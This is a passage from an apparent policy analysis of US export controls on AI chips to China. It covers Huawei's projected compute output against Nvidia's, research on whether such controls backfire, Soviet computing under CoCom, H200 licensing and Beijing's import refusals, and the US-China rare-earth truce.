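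Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the software that ran a model made the same Nvidia hardware almost five times as productive. Chinese labs have a strong incentive to find such improvements, and Huawei can learn from their work. But even if Huawei's chips achieved twice as much in practice and Nvidia's did not improve, Huawei's 2026 output would still be below 8% of Nvidia's.

**Memory from other sources.** Huawei could make more chips like the 950PR. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026), a Global Times article, reported that CXMT had begun mass production of a new generation of DRAM, including the slower type that the 950PR probably uses. Doubling the 950PR's output would add 380,000 H100e, which is a lot for Huawei but under 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026. SMIC's wafer supply would eventually limit production, and the chips would still be poor at generating text.

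Smuggled HBM would be more useful, but Epoch AI's estimate of it is speculative, based on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling. To test the forecast, Epoch AI modeled a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to 11 million H100e, about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling on that scale is implausible, but the scenario shows that Huawei's slow chips would hold it back even with plenty of memory.

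**Stacked logic.** Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals can take short vertical routes instead of long horizontal ones. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. It also reports a 41% reduction in power and a 13% higher clock speed, but it measured these at different settings, so a user can't get both at once.

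Large AI chips are much harder to stack than small phone chips. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of all pairs have two good dies, but for dies of 800 square millimetres, under 2% of pairs do, even before counting bonding faults. The factory can avoid pairing bad dies by testing them first and stacking only the good ones. AI chips also produce much more heat. Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in 2028, with each made on a far better process.

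US restrictions would do little to stop Huawei's first attempts to bond wafers together. Epoch AI's survey found no export controls on the machines that align and bond two wafers, although controls do cover some of the tools for wiring the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A future round of restrictions might well include these machines, but Chinese buyers may have many of them by then.

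**Domestic lithography.** Reuters (2025) reported that Chinese engineers, including former ASML employees, completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the official target is to make working chips with it by 2028, but that people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. A machine that makes working chips in a laboratory may still be too slow or unreliable for a factory.

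The latest announcement does not suggest a quick breakthrough. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it says is 90% domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts, since a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that South Korean experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions were pointless. The secrecy of the Shenzhen project makes any outside estimate uncertain.

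DUV machines may matter sooner. China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines and is moving towards limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). They wouldn't let SMIC print much finer patterns, but they could let it keep expanding if the Netherlands stopped all DUV sales. Neither kind of machine would quickly relieve the HBM shortage, because CXMT's immediate problem there is yield.

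### A high case for 2030

China's position could improve considerably after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese manufacturers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

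This would require the number of HBM wafers to grow about sixfold in the two years after 2028, and the Ascend 980 to get about three times as much compute from each gigabyte of HBM as the 960DT. Epoch AI assumed the 980's specifications by extending Huawei's trend of doubling speed with each generation, and calls the calculation far rougher than its estimates up to 2028.

Even so, 12 to 18 million H100e is between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei could remain far behind Nvidia in 2030 and still make enough compute in one year to train models well beyond those of 2026. The forecast is good evidence that China's share will stay small until about 2030, but much weaker evidence that Chinese labs will lack the compute for any particular level of AI.

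### Ninety per cent of a small market

Market share can easily overstate the strength of Huawei and its domestic rivals. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia's products had become scarce there, so Chinese companies could gain share even without making many more chips.

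Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. As a rough calculation, if Huawei makes 880,000 H100e, Chinese designers together make about 1.1 million. If this is 90% of the Chinese market by compute, the whole market is about 1.2 million H100e, or about 5% of Nvidia's output that year.

Such market shares probably leave out smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad. If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025 (about 480,000 H100e), the domestic share of new compute inside China would fall from 90% to about 65%. Chinese companies may be buying mostly domestic chips because few others are on sale, and many would probably still choose Nvidia's if they could.

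## Whether restrictions speed up the rival's industry

Some critics of the controls argue that the United States is building up the industry it wants to hold back, since Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made an early, cautious version of this argument, warning that restricting chips gives China a stronger economic reason to build a supply chain free of American technology, although doing so would be extremely hard. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, went further and accused the US government of "hastening" China's progress.

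For the controls to backfire in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The controls give Chinese makers customers who would otherwise have bought foreign products.
2. Chinese companies respond by investing more.
3. The investment leads to products that would not otherwise exist.
4. Those products arrive soon enough, and in large enough numbers, to outweigh the imports that China has lost.

A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For instance, a rise in research spending does not prove that anyone has built a better chip.

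### Who gets the customers

When the United States stops selling something to China, buyers there may turn to a Chinese supplier or another foreign one. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested this in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. They studied four American measures between 2020 and 2023, comparing exports of the restricted types of chips and chipmaking equipment with unaffected exports.

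The measures reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Exports from other countries rose at first, but the effect turned negative after about eight months, so they did not fill the gap for long. The loss of AI chips was presumably much larger than 21%, because the customs categories also include ordinary chips that the rules never covered. Chinese chip designers therefore gained customers.

The results for chipmaking equipment were very different. American exports did not change significantly, while exports from the other countries in the study rose by 66.2%, or roughly $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Chinese toolmakers had to compete with these machines, so the American rules protected them much less than proponents of the backfire argument assume. Some of the increase was stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls and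 may not last. This is awkward for Washington, because closer cooperation from its allies would leave Chinese toolmakers with less foreign competition at home.

### Investment after the 2007 rule

The best evidence that restrictions can raise investment comes from a BIS rule of June 2007. It required licences for certain goods, including some semiconductors, if the exporter knew or should have known that they would go to a military use in China. Many American companies could not tell which Chinese buyers had military ties, so they stopped selling the goods to avoid the risk.

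BIS had originally planned to cover 77 customs categories, but it dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped goods as a comparison. They divided Chinese importers into firms that had bought any of the 59 controlled goods before 2007 and firms that had bought only dropped ones, and calculated:

effect of the rule = change at importers of controlled goods − change at importers of dropped goods

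This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as China's general research boom. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
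| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The firms replaced only some of the lost goods with imports from other countries, and they began to do more research within two years. Patent applications unrelated to the controlled goods also rose by 41.6%, so the firms were evidently doing more than copying the missing parts. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the firms were just patenting foreign inventions. Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known abroad since 2008, and the number of patents granted rose too.

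Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361%, but from a very low starting level. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm each year, which implies that they started at about 0.02, or one application a year for every 50 suppliers. Across all 1,321 affected suppliers, the increase comes to about 90 applications a year.

There are two reasons for caution. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected importer with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in R&D spending did not. They also had to identify suppliers from tax invoices dating back only to 2014, so they would count companies that started making a controlled product after 2007 and succeeded, but not those that tried and failed.

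The timing is another problem because Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons between 2007 and 2011, according to earlier research cited in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). Electrical machinery and equipment was the largest group of controlled goods, so part of the measured increase in patents may reflect strategic filing. Matching firms within the same industry should reduce this problem, and the increase remained after this matching.

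### What happened to listed companies

Studies of companies on the Entity List are less encouraging for China. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with firms not on it that were in the same sectors and had similar patent histories. After being listed, firms filed fewer patents. The quality of their patents also fell, measured mainly by how often later patents cited them.

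Firms that had worked with American inventors accounted for most of the decline. American inventors had contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the main American, European and international offices between 2002 and 2012. The decline was smaller for firms with many earlier patents and for those in fields where China was already close to the United States. A listing also led unlisted Chinese firms that used technology from the sanctioned fields to file fewer patents, while unlisted firms that developed technology for those fields filed slightly more.

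Listed companies also shrink. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial records from 2012 to 2024 and found that a listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on its solvency. The true declines may be smaller, because the records do not show whether a listed company moved business to a new, unlisted one.

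Hayakawa and Yang found that listed firms did not significantly change their R&D spending between 2015 and 2022, although their assets fell. This may explain why several earlier studies reported that sanctions had stimulated research. Those studies measured R&D intensity, often defined as R&D spending divided by assets. If a company's assets fall by 36% and its R&D spending stays the same, its R&D intensity rises by 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) without any additional research.

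Subsidies may have helped these companies keep up their research. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms under a presumption of denial received more government support after being listed. Firms whose licences BIS reviewed case by case built up larger inventories instead, probably because they expected stricter rules later.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the United States restricted | Result |
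|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Certain goods, for military uses in China | Importers did more R&D and filed more patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Sales to named companies | Those companies filed fewer and weaker patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Sales to named companies | R&D spending did not change significantly |
| Albertson and colleagues | Sales to named companies | Companies shrank but stayed solvent |

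These results are compatible because losing access to one component is very different from being blacklisted. A company that can no longer import a component can still buy everything else it needs and work with foreign engineers, so it has a specific problem and most of its usual resources for solving it. A blacklisted company may lose many suppliers at once, along with the American researchers who helped it develop new products, leaving it with more problems and fewer people to work on them.

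The two studies also cover different time periods. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule, while Cao and colleagues mostly observed the first few years after a listing, since the number of listed firms did not rise sharply until 2018. Firms may recover later, once they have found new partners.

The AI hardware rounds combine both kinds of restriction. An unlisted Chinese cloud company that can no longer buy an H100 is in roughly the position of the importers of 2007. Huawei is more like the companies Cao and colleagues studied, though it is one of the strong firms they would expect to lose less.

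Cao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did both find more patenting among Chinese companies that supply the affected firms or fields. For AI chips, such suppliers include makers of memory and makers of chipmaking tools. If the controls are speeding up Chinese industry, the effect is probably strongest among them.

### From patents to working chips

Restrictions have sometimes led to products that would probably not have existed otherwise. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, Google could no longer provide its services for Huawei's phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. This required programmers but not restricted manufacturing equipment.

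AI chips are a much harder test because the United States has restricted both the chips and the means of making them. Controls on chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on tools and memory limit how many it can supply. CXMT, for example, has plenty of buyers for its HBM, but its yields are still low. More demand gives it money and practice, which should eventually improve its yields, but it cannot simply buy a mature manufacturing process.

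ITIF considers the broad restrictions on chips counterproductive, but it praised the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking equipment. These positions are consistent, because anyone who fears that chip controls will help Chinese manufacturers has good reason to support controls on the equipment those manufacturers need.

Defenders of the controls also reply that China was determined to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its national integrated circuit plan and Made in China 2025 had already put large amounts of public money into the industry. Bonnet and colleagues found that Chinese production capacity, if anything, expanded during the restrictions, and they think these long-standing policies probably caused this. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* reports that between 2015 and 2023 China's capacity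 in some parts of the industry grew more than four times as fast as world demand. Most of that period came before the first broad AI chip rules.

Huawei's research spending also fits this reply. The company spent 59.6 billion yuan on R&D in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to figures from Hayakawa and Yang. Spending grew about 19% a year in the three years before Huawei's listing and 12% a year in the four years after. Huawei kept increasing its research budget while its sales suffered, but the listing did not make the budget grow faster.

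The reply has its limits, because a government can pay for factories more easily than it can persuade private companies to buy worse chips. Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's products freely. The controls gave them one, and their engineers are now finding and fixing problems that Huawei might otherwise have taken years to discover. The United States had also restricted Huawei and the telecommunications company ZTE before 2022, so some of what happened before the first AI chip rules happened under American pressure.

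The controls have therefore probably sped up parts of China's industry, but nobody has measured by how much. The patent studies do not show this, since they cover earlier rules and a wide range of companies.

### Whether the gains outweigh the lost imports

One way to test the backfire argument is to assume that the controls caused all of China's chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips equal to 880,000 H100e in 2026. In a single quarter of 2025, Chinese companies tried to spend $16 billion on Nvidia's H20. The same money would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each, equal to 1 million H100e if the B300, like the earlier B200, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. One quarter's orders could therefore have bought more compute than Huawei is expected to make in all of 2026, if China had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips and Nvidia had been able to supply them.

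The comparison will become closer as Chinese production grows, but the imports China gives up will also grow. Nvidia may make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If China would otherwise have bought a tenth of that, the controls would have to add 10 million H100e a year to Chinese production to make up for the loss. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. The controls would then have to be responsible for 56% to 83% of Huawei's output, even if Nvidia's did not grow after 2028.

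The controls are probably still reducing China's total compute by a large amount. But they could also weaken US leverage, which compute totals don't measure, because China can keep making and using its own chips whatever Washington does next. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned that a separate Chinese supply chain would make it harder to govern AI through compute. Beijing may prefer a smaller supply of compute to a larger one that a foreign government could cut off.

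Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off with game theory, which analyses how each side's best choice depends on what the other does. According to Ansari's summary of their model in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), very strict controls can speed up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let the rival keep getting around them. The most effective controls are in between, with well-chosen enforcement and compliance costs that companies can bear.

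A simple example shows when a middle course would be best. The numbers are invented and are not from Yoon and colleagues. Suppose that without any restrictions a country imports 100 units of compute and makes 20. Let *s* be the strictness of the controls, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete and effective ban), and let *k* be the additional domestic production that a complete ban would cause:

total compute = 120 − 100*s* + *ks*²

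The controls remove imports in proportion to their strictness, *s*. The extra domestic production grows with the square of *s* because mild controls give buyers little reason to switch from imports.

| Extra production under a complete ban (*k*) | Total with no controls | Total with controls at half strength | Total with a complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 120 | 90 | 100 |
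| 120 | 120 | 100 | 140 |

If a complete ban adds 40 units to the rival's own production, it leaves the rival with less compute than any milder policy would. If it adds 80, the ban works less well than controls at half strength but still better than no controls. A ban leaves the rival with more compute than free trade only if it adds more than the 100 units of imports it cuts off. People who say that strict controls "backfire" do not always make clear whether they mean that milder controls would work better or that no controls would.

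Based on the 2026 figures, China's situation is close to the top row, or even more favorable to the United States, because its total domestic production is small compared with what it could otherwise import. But *k* is likely to grow as Chinese companies learn, so a ban that works well for three years might look much worse after fifteen.

### Soviet computing under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of computers, telecommunications systems and advanced machine tools to the Soviet bloc. Soviet chipmakers had little Western competition at home, and their government badly wanted them to catch up. The Soviet Union still did not develop a strong chip industry, which suggests that restrictions do not reliably create one.

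The Soviet semiconductor industry fell behind under export controls. In 1986 the CIA estimated that it trailed the American industry by eight to nine years, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a magazine for American diplomats. The agency mostly blamed Soviet production and management, and considered export controls only "possibly" a factor. Foreign technology that did reach the country often did little good. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused, and 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

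*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a history of CoCom and its lessons for China, reports that in 1978 the US Defense Department official in charge of export controls thought they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. It also reports the department's later calculation that the Soviet Union, by acquiring Western technology, had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The mid-1980s figure is well below the CIA's for roughly the same time. Despite its intelligence sources, the American government could not agree on how far behind the Soviet Union was, let alone how much of the gap was due to the controls.

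The Soviet Union had access to Western designs. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand KGB agents trying to steal foreign technology, and American and West German companies had helped it build its most advanced chip plant. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws on the historian Chris Miller to explain why this did not help more. The Soviet strategy was to copy, and by the time engineers had fully reproduced a Western plant, Western companies were using newer technology. Philip Hanson's research on the chemical industry found that imported plants left the Soviet Union dependent on more imports. In one case, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times.

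The Soviet case is good evidence that a protected market and a determined government are not enough for an industry to succeed. It is much weaker evidence that China will fail, because Soviet managers gained little by taking risks and their factories had poor connections with potential suppliers, whereas China has competing private companies that sell worldwide. Liu and colleagues found that private firms drove the response to the 2007 rule, although their sample included too few state-owned firms to show much about them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that Chinese companies are absorbing foreign technology and innovating with it in a way that Soviet companies did not.

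Miller's point about copying may still apply to parts of the chip industry. Even if China copies today's EUV machine, ASML will have improved its own machines by the time a Chinese factory can use the copy. Chinese companies may do better where they choose a different design, as Huawei has tried to do by linking thousands of slower chips.

### What the controls cost American companies

Even if the controls slow China down, they could reduce the American lead by cutting sales that fund research. According to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, supporters of strict controls tend to assume American technology will always be the best, while opponents fear they will encourage competing technologies that may eventually surpass it.

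The financial cost to American suppliers is fairly well established. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that they lost market value, bank lending, profits and jobs after their Chinese customers came under export controls. They also became less likely to do business with other Chinese companies, even when it was still legal. Their caution is understandable, since a supplier can be liable if a customer resells its products to a company under export controls. The Chinese companies meanwhile found new suppliers in China and in other countries.

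It is less clear whether this has harmed research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study that found no negative effect on innovation at thirty firms. But Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* describes ITIF modelling in which continued revenue losses reduce research and slow innovation. Bonnet and colleagues also cite research that found less innovation among American suppliers of restricted products.

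These findings differ partly because they measure different things. The New York Fed study deals mainly with finances, and a company can earn less for a while without cutting its research. The CSIS study came out only two years after the first broad round, when many ongoing research projects would have begun before the rules. It also covered a small number of companies during an AI boom that raised demand for many of their products. ITIF focuses more on the effects of many years of lower sales, which nobody can observe yet. The evidence so far therefore gives little reason to think the controls have already damaged American chip research, but it cannot rule out damage later.

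People who warn that export restrictions help foreign rivals in the long run usually cite American satellites. The United States restricted exports of satellite technology in 1999 to keep it from China, and European competitors benefited. The Foreign Service Journal reports that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, before recovering to about 50% for other reasons. The restrictions cannot explain the whole fall, since the 1995 figure is from four years before they began. But they seem to have helped foreign companies that could sell satellites without American paperwork.

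The danger of repeating this is greater for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Nvidia has no foreign competitor of similar strength, and as long as memory and packaging limit its output, it can sell other customers most of the chips it would have sold to China. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China alone. American toolmakers do have strong Japanese and European competitors, which greatly increased their sales to China while American exports stayed roughly level.

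## Relaxed rules and Beijing's refusals

American restrictions explain only part of Nvidia's lost sales in China. Since 2025 the US government has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China chips it had barred, first the H20 and then the more powerful H200. Both times the Chinese government kept most of them out. Relaxing US rules therefore adds to China's compute only if the Chinese government also lets the chips in.

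### The H20 comes back

In July 2025, three months after stopping sales of the H20, the Trump administration told Nvidia it would license them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal that included Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its chips could be tracked or switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. Over the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

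Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the ten weeks or so before the American restriction in April 2025, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter to late October. Sales had not recovered even though the ban lasted only three months.

### The H200: approvals without deliveries

The H200 was a much larger concession. It has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so it is good at both training models and generating text. Trump cleared it for sale in December 2025 but kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

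In January 2026, BIS began reviewing export applications for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyer had screening procedures, and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip had to pass through the United States for testing on its way to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on it.

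BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman published many of them in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 of them by May, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

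ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000 from Nvidia. But the tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark all these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

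Many of the chips seem to have reached Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already left US control but add nothing to mainland data centres.

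The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and hardly any before that. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, the price would be only $4,000 each. At a more realistic $25,000 to $35,000 each, they would cover about 70,000 to 100,000 chips. The figure also exceeds Nvidia's share of the American licences approved in May, which was at most 580,000 chips because AMD's share was at least 300,000.

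Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, and BIS approved more buyers in July. The two people may also have overestimated the stockpile. Either way, tens of thousands of H200s are probably in use on the mainland.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she gave no reason. Several reasons are plausible. Beijing was blocking large imports, BIS had issued its remote-access rule the day before, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned the previous week. Nobody has reported that either government ordered the halt.

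### Why Beijing turns chips away

Beijing's refusals are poor evidence that China no longer needs American chips. The country is short of compute, and its companies want the chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that meets the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

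The Chinese ministries involved have not explained their policy, but they had an obvious reason for caution. A company that builds its systems around an American chip can suddenly lose its supply, as buyers of Nvidia's H20 did in April 2025. Its engineers will also have spent years writing software for a product the company can no longer buy.

Beijing also wants to keep customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 across all companies. The officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

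This division makes technical sense because Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training. Moving a finished model to a new chip is also less risky than moving a months-long training run. Inference brings Huawei steady orders and many users who will find faults in its software. By rationing the H200, officials can relieve the worst shortage while keeping the inference market for Huawei.

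Bargaining may be another motive, though the evidence for it is weaker. If Beijing had welcomed every H200, American negotiators could have asked for concessions in return for each further batch. Leaving chips in warehouses lets Chinese officials signal that they will not concede much for access, while keeping the option of admitting the chips later. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, a new American rule could stop further shipments but could hardly bring those back.

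The policy means forgoing a reported stockpile equal to about two-thirds of the compute that Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. This mostly hurts the internet companies, while Huawei and the other chip designers get most of the benefit, so companies and officials may well disagree about how long to continue.

Requiring companies to keep most of their H200s abroad used to reduce this drawback. Chinese companies could train models on them in foreign data centres without bringing more American hardware into China. Since November, however, operators of large data centres have needed an American licence to serve Chinese companies. If BIS refuses many of those licences, Beijing will have to choose between importing more American chips and doing without them.

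### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

The main strategic argument for selling to China is that customers who use American chips will keep depending on them. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

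The argument for these sales rests largely on software. Developers who write for Nvidia's CUDA would have to replace their code, tools and habits if they moved to Huawei's chips. The more of them who stay with CUDA, the fewer there are to test and improve Huawei's alternative. The sales also shift revenue from Huawei to an American company, which can spend it on research. As long as the United States sells only older chips, its own labs keep the best ones, and the government can threaten to cut China off later.

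Critics reply that the chips add to China's compute as soon as they are installed, whereas any dependence takes years to develop. The licences BIS had approved by May covered at least 880,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026. Critics also expect China to build up its own industry whatever the United States sells, as it was already doing before 2022.

The disagreement depends largely on how much Chinese production each imported chip prevents:

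net gain in China's compute = compute imported − Chinese production that the imports prevent

Imports will probably prevent almost no Chinese chip production in 2026. Huawei has said that it cannot meet demand, and its output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. If Alibaba buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, Huawei can sell its chip to another customer. Imports could reduce Chinese production only later, by discouraging investment in new factories or keeping programmers from using Huawei's software. This would matter more around 2030, when Huawei may have enough memory and need more customers.

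Even then, the strategy would work only if Chinese companies were free to choose Nvidia. Beijing has reserved inference for domestic chips, which removes much of the effect Lutnick and Huang hoped for. It can let in a limited number of H200s for work that Chinese chips do badly and still guarantee Huawei a market. On those terms, the sales give China compute without making it much more dependent on Nvidia.

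Supporters of sales value Chinese dependence on US chips partly because the United States could then cut off the supply. But each cutoff gives Chinese companies more reason to switch to domestic suppliers. The H20 ban stopped about $2.5 billion of shipments that quarter, along with later orders, but it also used up some of this leverage.

The dependence argument supports avoiding abrupt bans on weak chips more strongly than it supports selling strong ones. Selling chips like the H20 adds little training compute and may keep some developers on CUDA. The H200 adds far more compute, and Chinese officials have done nothing since December 2025 to suggest that selling it has made them less determined to replace it.

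### What China can withhold in return

The United States also has to consider that China might stop selling it rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and other products. American companies need these magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

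China has repeatedly answered American restrictions with its own. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths.

The most serious exchange came that autumn. On 30 September 2025, the United States published the affiliates rule, which covers subsidiaries of listed companies. About ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology.

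Trump and Xi Jinping then met, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions, but only until January:

| Suspended measure | Government | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | China | About 10 January 2027 |
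| Restrictions on other critical minerals for the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, so it can slow deliveries even during the truce. *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes that extension to trade talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the US extension.

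The truce appears to have held back some American restrictions too. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had delayed adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with China. By mid-July, the department had gone longer without adding a Chinese company than at any time in over a decade. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

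CXMT is probably the most serious omission, because Huawei will depend on it for memory. A listing would make American tools and parts harder for CXMT to get, but the company has been stockpiling equipment since 2024. A later listing will do less, because CXMT will have had more time to install that equipment and learn to use it.

But the truce didn't prevent the round of 16 November, which came a week after China extended the rare-earth suspension. China did not visibly retaliate. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the other mineral restrictions, three days before that suspension was due to end, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). By then Trump and Xi had met again and were planning another meeting at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals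 in US trade war* (2026).

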